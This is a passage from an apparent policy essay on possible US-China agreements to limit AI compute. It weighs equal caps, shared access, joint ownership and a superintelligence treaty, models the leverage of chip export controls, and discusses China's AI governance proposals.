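Under the equal cap, both countries give up growth, but the main loss is China's chance of catching up. A common ceiling eliminates the United States' entire lead. China would have to pay for 50 more units and give up the chance to overtake, and the United States would probably have to sell it many of the chips. Washington would also fear that China might abandon the agreement just after drawing level, while Beijing would fear that Washington might leave early, when it was still ahead.

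Shared access works faster, because Chinese users could start renting American capacity at once. The United States would lose the use of 25 units and would have to watch for misuse. China would depend on its rival for more than half of its compute. If Washington ended the arrangement, the United States would again have 70 units and China 20.

Joint ownership might reduce that dependence. Each government fears that coming second in AI could leave it defenceless in a war, so Goldstein and Salib have proposed that both back a single laboratory, the best in the world. Neither could then fall behind the other, but they would have to share their most sensitive research, which takes far more trust than renting out chips.

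The treaty to halt superintelligence would set a common limit on training runs, below the compute used to train models that already exist. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 20 times the limit. American companies could keep using such models, but a country without one could no longer train its own. This would matter less to China than to most countries, because Chinese laboratories had large models of their own by 2026. But the United States would still have several times as many chips as China to run its models on.

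alesziegler thinks that China might accept a ceiling that was equal for both countries but is unlikely to accept a subordinate position, and Salib agrees about the second point. China's position on nuclear arms control, that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first, gives this some support. Beijing may expect the country that is ahead in AI to make the first cuts as well.

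### Are the present controls leverage or an obstacle?

A threat to throttle the chip trade gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would prevent the throttling. Let H be the harm that throttling would do to China. Let b be the probability that the United States would throttle if China refused a deal, and a the probability that it would do so even if China agreed. The threat is then worth

(b − a)H

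If H is 100, b is 0.9 and a is 0.2, the threat is worth 70, and China should accept limits that harm it less than that. If evidence of bad faith convinces Beijing that Washington will hold it back whatever it does, a might instead be 0.8, and the threat would be worth only 10 even though the chips are as valuable as before.

Washington has given Beijing reasons to doubt that US chip controls are mainly about AI safety. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes "freeze-in-place" policies that would strip China's chip industry of foreign support and largely confine Huawei to the Chinese market, and reports that BIS had drafted several such measures. The administration also sold H20 and H200 licences for a share of the revenue, which shows that it will relax controls in return for something. Bauerle Danzman (2026) argues in *A Strategy of Extraction* that such deal-making is displacing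 America's technology competition policy. But because Washington asked for money and not for safety commitments, the sales gave Beijing little reason to expect that better safety would earn it chips.

The value of H is uncertain too. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would double the compute gap to 12-fold in 2027. It puts the 2030 gap at 17-fold if China's chip production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows quickly, compared with 5-fold and 3-fold under a looser, transactional policy. The threat of throttling would therefore be much weaker if China had succeeded in making its own chips. If Washington wants to trade the controls for an agreement, it has good reason to do so soon.

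Beijing already forgoes many American chips to promote its own industry, and it can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts China's share of the world's rare earths at roughly 70%, and notes that Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes nearly the opposite view to Salib. She wants to keep safety talks separate from the wider economic contest, so that neither side uses shared dangers as leverage. She reports that 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China. An open threat to restrict China's chip supply would seem to confirm that warning.

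Her advice suits talks about accidents and testing better than talks about a compute agreement. Negotiators who want to limit compute have to discuss chips, and China would be unlikely to accept a limit while ignoring the controls that already restrict its supply. The negotiators could still avoid new threats and offer to relax existing controls in stages as inspectors confirmed each step.

Belfield defends building on the controls because they have bipartisan support and will probably last for years, so even a narrow path out of them would be an improvement for China. The argument is sound, but it leaves open how the path would work. Congress could write it into law and publish the conditions, or it could leave every decision to officials who have changed course repeatedly. Under the proposed treaty to halt superintelligence, China would help enforce controls against countries outside the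 agreement. Russia made a similar change when it helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement after years as a target of COCOM.

In late 2026 the more basic obstacle was that Washington was not asking for a slowdown, so a threat could not secure one. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

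### China's own proposals

China has spent several years proposing a different kind of institution. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, by consensus, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The same day, the government published an action plan covering shared infrastructure, open-source technology, safety standards and a larger role for the UN.

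These proposals answer two complaints that the American plans handle badly. They give countries without advanced AI a place in the institution from the start, and they treat access as a purpose of cooperation rather than a reward for obedience. O'Keefe acknowledges that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technology aid that comes with fewer conditions, and that some people in developing countries feel existing benefit-sharing programmes, such as the IAEA's, have fallen short of their aims.

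China would gain from its proposals too. A headquarters in Shanghai would give China more influence over standards, and countries that adopted its open models would depend less on American companies. Chinese officials can want that influence and also sincerely want wider access to AI, just as American officials can fear AI and also want to lead in it.

As safety measures, the proposals are much weaker than the American ones. They set no binding limit on training and give inspectors no right to enter data centres, in China or anywhere else. They would give little protection to a government afraid of losing control of AI, so Washington has a fair reason to want more. But Washington objected on broader grounds in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to exert centralized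 control over AI. That position rules out Belfield's agency as well as the one in Shanghai.

The two approaches could be combined. An organisation that already included many developing countries would be a more credible judge of safety rules than an agency of US allies. Its members would also have reason to accept inspections if certification gave them access to chips. China could make its proposal far more persuasive by giving the organisation the right to inspect Chinese laboratories first.
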